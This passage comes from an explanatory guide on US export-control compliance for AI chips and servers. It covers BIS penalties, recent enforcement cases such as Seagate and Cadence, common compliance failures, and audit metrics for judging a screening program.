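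Support teams often use a different computer system from sales teams, so a customer might send a failed power supply to a repair center in another country where nobody knows about the hold. The supplier should block the serial numbers in its repair, spare-parts and software systems, and tell its service contractors to do the same.

A company may need permission from BIS even to fix a breach, since storing or moving the servers is also forbidden. It can request permission under the section of the EAR that covers self-disclosures. BIS said in 2024 that companies don't need permission to return unlawfully exported goods to the United States.

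The Bureau of Industry and Security's May 2026 guidance did not require bona fide data center operators to stop using or servicing their chips, but it doesn't mention their suppliers. A server maker that wants to send parts to one of these sites shouldn't assume that the guidance allows it to.

### Recent penalties

For each violation, BIS can impose a civil penalty of $374,474, the figure it set in January 2025, or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater. A violation involving a single $299,000 AI server could therefore lead to a penalty of $598,000. Willful violations are crimes, punishable by fines of up to $1 million each and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also ban a company from exporting, which could do more damage than a fine.

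| Company | What it exported | Value | Penalty | Penalty as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | Hard drives to Huawei | About $1.1 billion | $300 million | 27% |
| GlobalFoundries, 2024 | Wafers to SJ Semiconductor, a listed Chinese company | $17.1 million | $500,000 | 3% |
| Cadence, 2025 | Chip-design tools to a listed Chinese military university | About $45 million | Over $140 million, including criminal penalties | About 310% |
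| Applied Materials, 2026 | Chipmaking tools to SMIC through South Korea | About $126 million | About $252 million | 200% |

Seagate's case began in August 2020, when BIS extended its foreign direct product rule to cover more foreign-made goods supplied to Huawei. Seagate's two main competitors stopped selling hard drives to Huawei, but Seagate continued for about a year. When competitors stop selling to a customer after a rule change, a company that continues needs a written legal reason for doing so.

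GlobalFoundries and Applied Materials both shipped to companies that BIS had added to the Entity List in December 2020. GlobalFoundries made a data-entry error that left the listed company, which packaged chips for a GlobalFoundries customer, out of its screening. It disclosed the violations itself and cooperated, so BIS reduced its penalty. Applied Materials sent partly built tools to South Korea for completion and then on to SMIC. It paid a penalty of twice the value of the shipments, the legal maximum.

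Cadence, a chip-design software company, pleaded guilty in July 2025. Its staff in China had hidden the customer's identity, and one manager had told colleagues to write the university's name only in Chinese characters and use a different name in English. Prosecutors gave Cadence partial credit for cooperating but none for self-disclosure.

The contrast between GlobalFoundries and the other companies fits BIS's claim that it rewards disclosure. But four cases can't show how much difference disclosure makes, because the goods, customers and companies' intentions also differed. Most of the recent AI chip cases, such as the Super Micro prosecution, are criminal cases about alleged smuggling, so they are even weaker evidence of how BIS would treat a supplier that reacted too slowly to a new rule.

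### Usual failures

Many failures come from gaps between departments or computer systems. A company's main system may block an order while a distributor ships the same product from its own stock. Screening can also miss companies that never receive an invoice, as happened at GlobalFoundries. A company can test for this by choosing a completed delivery, listing everyone who handled or used the goods, and checking whether it screened each one.

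Other failures come from treating a temporary decision as permanent. A salesperson may reuse last year's license exception after BIS has deleted it, or an employee may clear an alert because a colleague cleared it before. Every exception and suspension in the system should have an end date that triggers a new review.

Incentives can also undermine a good process. A manager whose bonus depends on shipping by December 31 shouldn't decide whether an operator's incomplete answer about its tenants is good enough.

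### How an outsider can judge a program

A buyer, lender or auditor can ask for figures that are hard to produce without a working program:

| Measure | How to calculate it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Time to hold | Hours from the rule's release to the hold on the last affected order | An average can hide one order that shipped |
| Missed orders | Affected orders that a later search found but the first did not | Zero means little if nobody searched again |
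| Verified owners | Share of open orders, by value, with current evidence of the ultimate parent | A customer's unsupported statement isn't verification |
| Open alerts | Number of unresolved alerts and the age of the oldest | Staff may close alerts carelessly to improve the figure |
| Shipments with open alerts | Number released before someone resolved the alert | Should be zero |
| Required notices | Share of unlicensed shipments of covered chips and servers with a notice to the recipient | Should be 100% |

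A company should measure the share of orders with verified owners by value, because large orders carry more risk. If it has verified the owners for 90 of its 100 orders, but the other ten make up $400 million of a $1 billion order book, the share is 90% by number of orders and 60% by value.

An auditor can check for careless work by reviewing a random sample of dismissed alerts. If all 59 alerts in a sample were dismissed correctly, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 5%.

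The auditor's most revealing test is to pick a past rule change, such as the remote access rule, and ask the company to reconstruct its order book for that day and sort it again. If its program is good, the company should produce nearly the same list as it did in November and be able to explain every difference. If it can't reconstruct the list, it will also struggle to show BIS why it allowed a particular shipment.
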